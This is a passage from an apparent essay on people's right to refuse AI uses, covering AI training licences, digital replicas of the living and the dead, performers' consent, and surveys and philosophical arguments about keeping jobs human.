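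By then, reports of quite different plans had appeared. The News/Media Alliance describes a proposal to protect developers from copyright claims if they pay into a fund or reach a set number of deals with rightsholders. The Digital Creators Coalition also lists statutory licences and extended collective licences, and IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) describes a leaked opt-out plan. The government had published no draft law at the start of November. Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, warned that Australia could become a copyright "tax haven" for AI companies, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026), an article from a think tank that opposes the plans.

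The fund and the set number of deals would be the worst of these for authors who refuse. A developer could sign contracts with willing authors and then use the books of unwilling ones too, unless the law also let those authors opt out. A statutory licence would be a liability rule, meaning developers could use books without consent if they paid. Authors who want money might do well under either arrangement, and a small author with no agent might do better than by bargaining alone, but authors who refuse would be paid for a use they had not agreed to.

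A scheme that serves both groups would not be hard to design. A collecting society could license only the works of authors who have joined and agreed to AI training. Judging by the British figures, many writers would join, and developers could deal with one organisation instead of thousands of authors. Developers would still have to do without the books of authors who stayed out, and some writers who would have agreed would never hear of the scheme. To include those writers, some governments prefer extended licences, which cover all authors until they opt out. But an author who doesn't opt out in time can't get her book out of a trained model, which is worse than missing a small fee that she could still earn later by joining.

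In early December 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee backed payment for creators whose work trains AI, and a large law firm was looking into a class action on their behalf. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, thinks neither settles the hard question of whether developers must ask creators first. A payment scheme determines who gets the money, but the government has yet to decide whether permission is required.

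## Digital replicas of the living and the dead

A digital replica imitates one particular person's voice or appearance, so nobody can argue that this person hardly matters to it, as a developer can argue about one book in a model trained on hundreds of thousands.

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, which turned a typed description into a realistic video with sound, along with an app for sharing the results. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) reports that people downloaded the app a million times in less than five days. Many of them used it to make videos of dead celebrities.

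### What OpenAI did when people refused

Some Sora videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to Michigan Public (2025). King's daughter Bernice objected that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, Fortune (2025) reported. On 16 October OpenAI and the King estate announced a pause on videos of him. OpenAI said there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately have control, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. It added that other estates could ask it to exclude someone.

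OpenAI had an opt-in rule for living people from the start. Users could record their own face and voice and choose who could make videos with them. But Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found that people were generating his likeness without his consent, and he told the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In a joint statement of 20 October, reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI kept the opt-in rule and promised to enforce it better.

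The dead got only an opt-out, which their representatives have to use for them. SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told NPR that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). Most dead people do not have a well-organised estate or a famous daughter, as King does.

Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The reason was that it used too much computing power, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. In October 2026 the company was planning to bring it back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. The King estate's agreement with OpenAI did not bind the company's rivals, which kept developing their own video generators, so anyone whose refusal rests on one company's policy has to start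 again with the next company.

### Why a face or voice is the clearest case

A novelist who borrows Kant's language has to show that using her book amounts to using her. Someone whose face and voice a machine has copied hardly needs that argument, because viewers see her apparently saying and doing things she never chose, and they may judge her for them.

The harm does not depend on lost sales either. Around 1900 a flour company printed some 25,000 posters with the portrait of Abigail Roberson, a teenager from Rochester, New York, without asking her. She had no modelling career to damage, but she said the posters humiliated her and made her ill. New York's highest court rejected her claim in 1902. After a public outcry, legislators passed a law the next year forbidding advertisers to use a person's name or picture without written consent.

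Excluding one person is also fairly easy and takes little away from other users. When OpenAI blocked videos of King, users could still make videos of an invented preacher or of anyone else the rules allowed. The model may have learned from footage of King, and removing that influence would be difficult, but filtering requests and outputs deals with most of this complaint.

A filter has to recognise a face to block it. That is easy for a film star, but a private person who wants her face blocked might have to give the company her photograph. An opt-in rule avoids this if the system rejects any uploaded picture of a real person until that person has agreed.

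Voices raise another difficulty because two people can sound alike. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. The next year OpenAI presented a voice called Sky, which Johansson thought was eerily similar to hers. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said the voice was another actress's natural one. If that is right, the other actress lost the role because of how she sounds. Johansson's refusal should stop a company from imitating her or trading on the resemblance, but it gives her no say over someone else's voice.

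### What the laws give a refuser

In the United States the main protection is the right of publicity, which mostly comes from state law. In 1953 a federal appeals court held that a baseball player could grant a chewing-gum company the exclusive right to use his photograph. The ruling made a person's likeness a kind of property. The law professor Jennifer Rothman argues in *The Right of Publicity* (2018) that treating likeness as property can make people lose control of their own identities, because they may sign the right away to a manager or studio.

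The case of Tom Waits shows what the right does for someone who won't sell. Waits had publicly refused for years to sing in commercials. In 1988 an advertising agency hired an imitator to sing like him in a radio advertisement for Doritos, a snack made by Frito-Lay. Waits sued, and the jury awarded him:

- $100,000 for the market value of his services
- $200,000 for his injured feelings
- $75,000 for damage to his reputation and future earnings
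- $2 million to punish the companies

An appeals court upheld these sums in 1992. The first is a market price for something Waits had never offered for sale, and the advertisement had stopped running long before the verdict. The fourth sum probably helps people who refuse the most, because without it a company could treat the expected damages as a licence fee and go ahead.

Lawmakers have treated sexual images more strictly. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or AI-made, of an identifiable adult without her consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Paying the victim afterwards does not undo the crime. An adult may still consent to publication and charge for it. The law does not let children consent, so for them it works as an inalienability rule.

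Denmark's likeness bill would forbid people to share realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced it on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had expected an earlier draft to take effect in July.

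The bill follows a political agreement of June 2025 that would give people a right to have imitations taken down and let the authorities fine platforms that failed to act. Stones Law notes that the agreement includes no criminal penalties and no special right to compensation, although ordinary civil claims remain possible. The culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, acknowledged that the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a video removed there may stay visible abroad.

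The American NO FAKES bill would give every individual, famous or not, a federal right over digital replicas. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (Donaldson, 2026). On 30 September Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). One senator's objection only stops a bill from passing by unanimous consent, so the Senate could still vote on it. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January.

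The design of the NO FAKES Act partly answers Rothman's worry. People could license the right but not transfer it during their lifetime, as described in IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). A licence could last at most ten years, or five for someone under 18, according to PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*. Someone who signed a bad licence at 20 would therefore regain control of her voice by 30.

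| Law | What needs consent | What a refuser can get | Veto or damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State publicity rights | Mostly advertising and other commercial uses | Money, and sometimes a court order | A veto on paper, but often only damages in practice |
| Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images | Removal within 48 hours, and possibly a prosecution | Veto |
| Danish bill | Sharing realistic imitations | Removal in Denmark, and ordinary civil claims | Veto over sharing |
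| NO FAKES bill | Making or distributing replicas | Removal by platforms, and a lawsuit | Veto, backed by damages |

Even the vetoes in the table mostly take effect after somebody has published the replica and the person has found it, and by then millions may have watched it. If a company blocks replicas before anyone makes them, as OpenAI meant to do for living people, and the block works, it protects people who refuse better than any of these laws do.

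### Who can refuse for the dead

Martin Luther King Jr.'s family has argued for decades about the use of his likeness. In the early 1980s, a company selling plastic busts of King asked the family's King Center to endorse them. The Center refused, but the company went ahead and said it was setting aside 3% of the price as a contribution. Georgia's Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that King's right of publicity had passed to his heirs, even though he had never used it commercially.

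The heirs have not always agreed since. In 2014 the estate, which King's sons then controlled, asked a court to make Bernice King hand over their father's Nobel medal and travelling Bible so that the estate could sell them. She called the objects sacred. The family settled in 2016, and the medal and Bible went to her brother Martin. In 2018 the estate let a truck manufacturer use one of King's sermons in a Super Bowl commercial. In another part of the sermon, King warns about advertisers who persuade people to buy expensive cars. The King Center said that neither it nor Bernice King was responsible for the licence.

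An estate's consent can be poor evidence of what the dead person would have wanted, so it matters whose interest the law protects. One view, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended in *Harm to Others* (1984), is that some of a person's interests, such as her interest in her reputation, survive her. On that view, her own wishes should decide, and her heirs should not be able to sell permission she refused to give. Another view is that the dead cannot be harmed and the law protects the people who grieve for them. On that view, the heirs' wishes matter most, but only while someone is left to grieve.

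People can reduce the guesswork about their wishes by putting them in writing. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left a trust that restricts the use of his name and image for 25 years after his death. In 2025, his daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. It seems right for a written refusal like his to bind heirs as well as strangers. Later generations may see good uses that he could not have foreseen, but a time limit allows for those once it expires.

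American states protect a person's voice and likeness for very different lengths of time after death. New York protects performers for 40 years and California for 70. Tennessee protects everyone for ten years, and then only while someone keeps using the right commercially. The 2026 NO FAKES bill would give heirs the right for ten years at first and 70 at most. In earlier versions, heirs could renew the right only by showing that they had recently authorised some public use of the voice or likeness.

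A use-it-or-lose-it rule makes sense for trademarks because it frees unused names. Applied to a dead person's image, it takes control from a family that wants a dead parent left alone, while an estate that sells the parent's image keeps control for decades. The law could instead separate the right to refuse from the right to sell. Close relatives could block replicas for a fixed period, even if they had never earned money from the person's image.

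Relatives may still disagree. For the documentary *Roadrunner* (2021), the director Morgan Neville used an AI copy of the late chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain's voice to read a few lines Bourdain had written. Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor and been told Bourdain would have been fine with it. Ottavia Busia, who had been married to Bourdain, replied that she had not said so.

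If the dead person left no instructions, the safest rule for realistic replicas may be to require consent from any surviving partner and all the children. One child could then hold out for money, but would have little bargaining power, because a film-maker could hire an actor or show the person's letters on screen instead. The same rule would be far too strict for photographs or biographies, which families have no general right to stop.

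### Satire, news and history

Many people would like to veto mockery of themselves, but courts have good reasons to refuse. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that the preacher Jerry Falwell could not collect damages for a crude magazine parody of him, because no reasonable reader would have taken it for fact. The parody did distress Falwell, but if public figures could block offensive jokes about themselves, they could block criticism too.

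A realistic replica complicates this because viewers may take it for fact. The Danish bill allows satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe told the press that the line would be hard to draw and that the courts would have to decide. Somebody had turned one of her photographs into a video in which she seemed to speak. She considered it a violation even if it ended with a note calling it satire, but her bill may not prevent similar videos.

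One useful test is whether a use needs a believable copy. A cartoonist or an impersonator can ridicule a minister without one, and a clear label that stays on screen throughout removes most of the deception from a replica. Political satire with such a label should usually be allowed even if the politician refuses. A private person has a much better claim to stop the same kind of video, because the public gains little from seeing her mocked.

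News organisations seldom need an exemption from a veto, since genuine footage is not a replica. But they may need to show a fake to expose it, and the person depicted should not be able to stop them. Historians and film-makers need more freedom. When Ava DuVernay made *Selma* (2014), about King's campaign for voting rights, another production already held the film rights to his speeches, so she had to write new ones in his style. That was a copyright problem, but it shows how an estate's control can hinder serious work about the dead. Heirs should therefore have a say over machine-made copies of the person, but not over portrayals by actors.

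The NO FAKES bill excludes some replicas on free speech grounds. According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, the 2026 version also exempts libraries, archives and research institutions, and lets people contest a removal. The right to contest is important because a platform facing large penalties has a reason to take down lawful satire as soon as anyone complains.

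### Consent as a condition of work

Performers face a different problem, because the person asking for their consent often decides whether they work. SAG-AFTRA's 2023–2026 film and television contract, which ended a 118-day strike, required producers to get clear consent that the performer signed or initialled separately, and to give a reasonably specific description of how they would use the replica.

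The pay depended on how the producer made the replica. If the performer took part, for instance by standing for a scan, the producer owed her for the days she would have worked to shoot the same scenes in person. A producer who built a replica from existing footage had to negotiate a fee with her. Her consent continued after her death unless she had limited it. If she had died without consenting, the producer had to ask her representative for consent, or ask the union if the producer could not find a representative.

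When producers must pay actors for the days a replica saves, they have much less reason to prefer the replica. This protects actors who would rather perform in person as well as those who want the money. But critics of the contract objected that a producer could hire someone else if an actor refused a replica. A star can refuse and keep the part, but a background actor who needs the day's wages and knows that many others would take the job has much less choice. Debra Satz's test for noxious markets fits this case well because one side can dictate the terms.

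Consent under those conditions is still useful because the performer learns what she is agreeing to and gets a record she can enforce, but it is weak evidence that she does not mind. A stronger rule would forbid producers to ask about replicas before hiring a performer or to dismiss her for refusing. Most productions could manage under this rule, since she could act the scene herself. It would not suit a film that needs a replica from the outset, such as one that shows an actor 40 years younger. In that case, the producer could reasonably make the replica part of the job.

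California has taken a more modest step. Since 2025, its law has barred enforcement of a contract term that lets a company use a replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the performer had no lawyer or union representing her. A company can satisfy this rule with a precise description, even if the performer felt unable to refuse.

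The union's 2025 video game contract also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Otherwise, a studio could keep working with copies of the striking performers, and each performer's earlier consent would weaken their collective refusal to work.

People outside the entertainment industry have no union to negotiate for them, and they may consent by clicking "I agree". The digital rights groups Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation have raised this concern about the NO FAKES bill, Tech Jacks Solutions reports. Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* says the bill requires a licence to describe the intended uses. That would help if courts read the requirement strictly, but an app could still put a specific description on page 30 of its terms. A licence for someone's face should need a separate signature, as it did under the actors'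 contract, and the app should still work for people who do not sign.

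## Jobs that people want kept human

A performer who refuses a digital replica objects to a machine copying her. People also object to machines doing certain jobs, even when the machine imitates no one. They want a human priest, judge or therapist, and a better or cheaper machine may not change their minds. Some want this only for themselves, while others think nobody should use the machine, a position that is much harder to justify.

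### Which jobs people would close to AI

In 2025 the Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley tested how much of this resistance better technology would overcome. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated ten occupations drawn at random, for a total of 23,570 ratings (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, *Morally Repugnant AI?*, 2026).

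Respondents read a job's official description and said whether employers should use AI to assist the workers or to automate the core tasks. They answered first for AI as it then was, then for an imagined AI that outperforms people at a much lower cost. A majority supported automating 30% of the occupations with existing AI and 58% of them with the imagined one. Much of the resistance therefore depends on AI's performance and cost rather than being categorical. Using AI to assist workers was far less controversial. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a repost of a Harvard Business School article, reports 94% support for it with current AI and nearly 96% with the imagined version.

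Friis and Riley wrote a seven-item scale of moral repugnance to find objections that better performance would not remove. One item reads, "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." Another asks whether respondents would feel betrayed if they discovered AI doing the job. The researchers averaged each person's answers into a score from 1 to 7, then averaged the scores for each occupation. They classed automating an occupation as repugnant if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average lay above the midpoint of 4, and as permissible if the whole interval lay below 4. If the interval included 4, they called the public ambivalent.

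People found it repugnant to automate about 12% of the occupations, or roughly 110, including clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists. Repugnance scores averaged 5.91 for clergy and 5.86 for childcare workers, but only 2.31 for search marketing strategists, according to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI*.

The 12% is rough because only about 25 people rated each occupation. If their scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the confidence interval would be the average plus or minus about 0.7 points, and an occupation would need an average of about 4.7 to count as repugnant. The public may therefore object to automating more jobs than the study lists. The averages also don't show disagreement among raters, and several people who rated an occupation averaging 4.8 may well be happy to see a machine do it.

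The scale could also give the same score to two people whose objections lawmakers would need to keep apart. One might feel betrayed if her own therapist turned out to be a machine, yet see no reason to keep machines out of other people's therapy. The other might never want therapy but still think that machines should not provide it.

People can object more to a machine taking on some parts of a job than others. In 2024 the website Catholic.com launched a chatbot that appeared as a priest. After a public backlash, it removed the clerical title within two days and kept the chatbot as a lay theologian (Zheng 2026, *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*). Many critics seem to have objected more to a machine posing as a priest than to software answering questions about doctrine. Similarly, few parents would mind if a machine filled in a childcare worker's forms. Downes and colleagues found such distinctions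 when they asked academics and communications professionals how they used generative AI. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture.

### Opponents whom evidence would not move

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues asked people whether evidence would change their minds. Their preprint, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, reports four studies. In the first, they measured moral language in American news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much as in coverage of vaccines and genetically modified food.

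They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use outright. Most opponents said that their view would not change even if AI proved beneficial. They also tended to object to small amounts of use as well as large ones and to think the use wrong for everyone. These answers are much like those of people who hold protected values.

In the last study, the researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 and 573 days and gave them a task where using AI would help them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. This is better evidence than the other surveys provide, because participants gave up a real benefit by avoiding AI. The study doesn't show that moral conviction caused the avoidance, because people who condemn AI may also have had less practice with it.

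The researchers add that people with moral objections usually defended them on practical grounds, such as errors or costs. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) concludes that someone whose practical reasons fail one after another is feeling, not thinking. That may be true of some opponents, but others may give practical reasons because they expect nobody to listen to any other kind. Indifference to benefits also does not show that someone is unreasonable. A person who opposes child labour would not change her mind on learning that it was profitable. In a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) agrees that a rule-based stance against AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it actually is.

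In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) looked for the qualities that make people object to ways of using or treating AI. They asked 589 American adults to rate the acceptability of 12 ways each, from a list of 100, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants also ticked whether each one was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. Average acceptability ran from 1.31 for letting AI decide on launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

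The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between the 100 items, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. For uses by organisations, unnaturalness had the largest effect. The model predicts that acceptability would be 2.6 points lower if everybody ticked "unnatural" than if nobody did, compared with 1.6 points for risk. A company can reduce risk by improving its product, but it is not obvious how it could make a robot companion less unnatural. The 91.4% overstates how well the qualities predict acceptability, because the same people judged both. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the qualities predicted 46.6%.

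People with more experience of AI found its uses somewhat more acceptable. Some current objections may therefore fade as people get used to AI. But people who already like AI are also more likely to try it, and a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What the surveys cannot show

Friis and Riley asked people to imagine a better and cheaper AI, and assumed that they could. But someone who believes that only an ordained person can give absolution will not accept that a machine might do it better than a priest. Her answer looks like a refusal of a better service, but she may think that no machine can provide it at all. Something similar may be true of childcare, if part of the job is to be a person whom the child comes to trust.

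The respondents also judged other people's jobs. Riley said in the Harvard article that people may be less comfortable once automation begins, when they have more at stake. Workers who judge their own tasks can be more welcoming of AI. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) collected workers' views on 844 tasks and found that many wanted AI to take over some of their tasks to free time for more valuable work. A nurse may be glad to have AI do her paperwork even if the public wants nursing itself kept human.

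A survey cannot establish that an objection deserves legal force. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues found that people who reject a use of AI often reason from rules instead of weighing benefits and drawbacks, and that they are less accepting of uses that replace workers. This helps explain the survey results, but majorities have held bad rules before, such as those about who may marry or which women may work. Someone who wants a job kept human has to give a reason that would count even if she were in the minority.

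### Decisions that a person owes to another

The philosopher Susienka offers such a reason in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She supposes that an AI reaches the same decisions as human experts, which sets aside accuracy and bias, and asks whether a defendant sentenced by the AI has still lost something.

She thinks so, and starts from what philosophers call recognition respect, the respect people are due simply because they are people, whatever anyone thinks of their merits. A judge has a duty to show it to the defendant, and a doctor to the patient, because of the relationship between them. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, respect requires that a person understands what this means for that particular life, endorses the decision and takes responsibility for it. A machine that produces the sentence cannot do this, and court staff who merely announce its output don't do it either.

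Tasioulas makes a similar complaint, that a robot judge cannot answer for its sentence as a fellow citizen. Susienka's version also applies when nobody asks for an answer because the decision is right. It explains, without appealing to disgust or habit, why people may keep refusing however much the technology improves, since it still wouldn't give them another person's attention.

Having a human sign off on an automated decision may not be enough. Susienka cites Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise automated systems may be reluctant to intervene and may mainly absorb the blame. The same problem arises without AI. A judge who hears sixty bail cases in a day may give none of them real thought, and an exhausted doctor may barely look up from the screen. If defendants are owed someone who bears the weight of the decision, they are owed enough human judges to make that possible. Courts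 that already fail to provide this cannot use the argument to reject machines without admitting their own failure.

Accuracy raises a harder problem, which falls outside Susienka's assumption. Suppose an AI doctor missed half as many cancers as a human one. A patient may still prefer the human, just as she may refuse an operation that would save her life. But a hospital that imposed the human on every patient out of respect would let some of them die. Susienka accepts that a society may choose AI, all things considered, provided it admits the loss. She would also let people have AI judges if they want them, for instance because human judges have treated them with prejudice. Her argument therefore supports a right to a human decision, but not a general ban on AI decisions.

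It also covers fewer jobs than Friis and Riley's list. Judges, doctors and social workers make decisions that can change a life, and they owe duties to the person concerned, while athletes and artists owe no comparable duty to their audience. Therapists and childcare workers fall in between, since they rarely make such decisions but have a relationship with one vulnerable person. The loss from automating their jobs would be that nobody cares about a client or child who had reason to expect that somebody did.

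### Whether "dignity" is a usable word

Susienka frames her argument in terms of human dignity, a word that some ethicists think does more harm than good. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, point out that the European Union's AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it. Writers have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for elderly people.

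Rueda and colleagues base part of their case on a distinction between two meanings of dignity. Status dignity depends on a person's rank, conduct or achievements, and can be lost. Intrinsic dignity is the worth that every human being has, and in the Christian and Kantian traditions nobody can take it away. If dignity in this sense is inviolable, a machine cannot damage it, and the claim that AI threatens it makes little sense. They suggest that critics probably mean that someone treats a person as if she had no dignity. But then critics should say what the mistreatment consists of, which is usually something more specific, such as discrimination, loss of autonomy or the absence of human contact. Rueda and colleagues would prefer people to argue about those things directly, and they say that the word "dignity", used alone, can end a discussion.

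Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, reply that writers should specify each time which kind of dignity they mean and whether they are describing what a designer intended or what a user felt. Researchers already have questionnaires that measure whether people feel respected. Lamberton and colleagues also argue that neither autonomy nor equality can replace dignity, just as income, education and occupation all contribute to socioeconomic status but none can replace it.

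Tamez and Symons usefully separate the intrinsic dignity of human beings from the dignity of the judiciary, which can diminish over time. A court that let a chatbot pass sentence might respect every defendant's rights and still make itself ridiculous. Because this harms the institution, a defendant who was content with the chatbot could not waive the objection on everyone else's behalf.

But measuring dignity precisely has a drawback for people who refuse categorically. Lamberton and colleagues accept that dignity may sometimes rank below scientific discovery or efficiency. Once officials measure dignity on a questionnaire and weigh it against other goals, it no longer works as the barrier Kant described. That seems the right result for policy, because two people can invoke dignity for incompatible demands, and officials have to choose between them.

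One practical way to handle the dispute is to remove the word "dignity" and see whether an argument remains. Susienka's does, because she can say that a judge owes the defendant a person who takes responsibility for the sentence. Someone who says only that an AI baker is an affront to human dignity, and cannot say who is mistreated and how, has no argument left to weigh.

### "I want a human" and "nobody may use a machine"

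A woman who wants a human therapist for herself is making a first-party refusal, which leaves other people free to use AI. A woman who wants the law to forbid AI therapy is making a third-party refusal, which would stop strangers from talking to a machine they have chosen.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the standard objection to the ban. Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. A man who prefers to tell his troubles to a chatbot harms nobody else.

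Mill's principle allows some regulation. He would let an official seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. By the same reasoning, a state can require an AI therapist to identify itself as a machine, meet safety tests and keep what clients say confidential. Mill also excluded children from the principle. A toddler cannot choose an AI nanny, and if the nanny damaged the toddler's development, the harm would fall on the child rather than the parent who chose it. A ban on machines is therefore easier to defend for childcare than for therapy, though the two jobs had similar places on the closed list.

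Illinois has come close to the ban. A 2025 state law forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, but lets therapists use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. The law restricts sellers, so people can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot without breaking it. Its supporters mainly argue that untested products endanger vulnerable people. Mill could accept that argument, but it would weaken if the products tested well. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among people who used a chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list. If such results accumulate, legislators who acted for safety should loosen the law, and any who would keep it whatever the trials found are enforcing a moral objection.

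In *Offense to Others* (1985), Feinberg considered whether such an objection could be enough to justify a legal ban. He allowed the law to forbid some merely offensive conduct, after weighing the offence against the value of the conduct. For him, it mattered how intense and widespread the offence was, whether people could easily avoid it, and whether the offender could have acted elsewhere. His examples involve a crowded bus, where passengers cannot escape a neighbour who behaves disgustingly.

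AI therapy happens on a private phone, so someone who objects to others using it is offended only by knowing that it goes on. Feinberg took this kind of offence seriously, since it can be deep, but he concluded that it could not justify a criminal law. People offended in this way usually think that the act is wrong, without claiming that it wrongs them. If offence at merely knowing about an act were enough to justify a ban, a majority could forbid any private act by being upset enough. By contrast, if a crematorium let a machine lead a funeral without telling the family, the mourners would be present, unable to leave and personally wronged.

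In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that chatbots imitate the language of people who respect each other but cannot give respect, so someone who treats a chatbot as a moral equal may fail to respect herself. She might accept this as a reason to change her habits, but it is a poor reason for a law, because forcing her to respect herself would override the judgement that respect is supposed to honour. The argument also does not apply to someone who knows she is talking to a machine and uses it as a diary that replies.

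Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) explains what goes wrong when officials simply count opinions. It separates personal preferences, about what someone wants for herself, from external preferences, about what other people should have. Suppose a clinic can afford one counselling service for 100 residents. Twelve would use an AI counsellor, eight would use a human, and 80 would use neither. If the clinic counts only the people who would use the service, it chooses the AI by 12 to 8. But if 50 of the other 80 think counselling ought to be human and the clinic counts them too, it chooses the human by 58 to 12, because of the preferences of people who would not use the service.

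Dworkin thought this denied people equal concern, since some would lose out merely because others disapproved of how they live. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice, since each of the 100 has one vote. Hart was right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin's distinction still shows why a high repugnance score is a poor basis for a ban, because the scale gives the same weight to people who would use a service and people who would not.

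### Sen's paradox

Officials might hope to respect private choices and also give people whatever they unanimously want. In his 1970 paper *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen proved that these aims can conflict. In his example, two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, face three options for a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes.

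| Option | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | Best | Worst |
| Prude reads it | Middle | Best |
| Lewd reads it | Worst | Middle |

Prude would rather nobody read the book, but she would read it herself to keep it from Lewd, because she thinks it would be a bad influence on Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more.

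Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business, so her preference decides, and she prefers that nobody read it. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, and Lewd prefers to read it. Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, and economists' Pareto principle says that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers. Society therefore ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. Every option loses to another, so society has no best choice.

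The same thing can happen with a subscription to an AI therapist that only one person can use. Suppose Prude would sit through the sessions herself to keep Lewd from confiding in a machine, and Lewd thinks the sessions would do Prude good. If officials weigh both people's opinions about each other as well as their right to choose for themselves, every option ranks below another, so none comes out best.

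Sen responded that the Pareto principle should sometimes give way, because a unanimous preference may deserve no weight if it rests on people's wishes about each other's private lives. Other writers suggested that Prude and Lewd could make a contract that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Sen doubted that this would help much, because somebody would have to check that she was reading it and that he had not found another copy. People who value privacy have reason not to want such a contract enforced.

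A categorical refuser would not have agreed to the contract. Suppose that Prude would never use an AI therapist herself, so she ranks nobody's use first, Lewd's use second and her own use last. She and Lewd then disagree about every pair of options, so the Pareto principle does not apply. Their private choices put Lewd's use first, nobody's use second and Prude's use last. This ranking is not circular, and it lets Lewd use the therapist while Prude goes without. Someone whose objection is about her own treatment therefore causes no paradox. The paradox arises when she would give up her own refusal in order to control what someone else does.

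### When other people's choices close the human service

Loss of choice is a stronger argument for a ban than offence. Other people's private choices can lead to nobody employing human therapists any more, and a right to choose one is then of little use.

Suppose a counselling practice costs $300,000 a year to run and has 200 clients, who each pay $1,500. If 80 of them switch to an AI service, the remaining 120 must pay $2,500 each to keep it open. If that drives away another 60, the last 60 must pay $5,000 each, and the practice will probably close. Nobody will have decided that it should close, and the first 80 may have wanted it to stay open. Radin discusses a similar worry about markets, which she calls a domino theory, that selling something drives out the version people used to give freely.

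The effect is strongest where a service has high fixed costs, such as a rural nursery or a parish church. A therapist can work alone from a rented room, so some can stay in business when demand falls. But many patients do not pay for their own therapy. If an insurer decides that an AI service is good enough and stops covering human therapists, most patients lose their choice at once, even if few of them preferred the AI. Decisions by insurers, employers and health ministries probably threaten human services more than the choices of individual users do.

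This gives the woman who wants a human therapist a personal interest in what others do, so Dworkin's complaint about external preferences does not apply to her. It doesn't follow that she may stop the others. Mill thought that someone who loses out in fair competition has no right to be protected from the loss, and a bookshop cannot forbid its customers to read electronic books. The state can protect her interest in keeping the human service by paying for the service or requiring insurers to cover it. Banning the machine would also protect that interest, but it would take the machine away from everyone who prefers it, including people who could never afford a human therapist. A ban would make sense only if the human service could not survive otherwise and people needed it badly enough.

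### Rights to a human alternative

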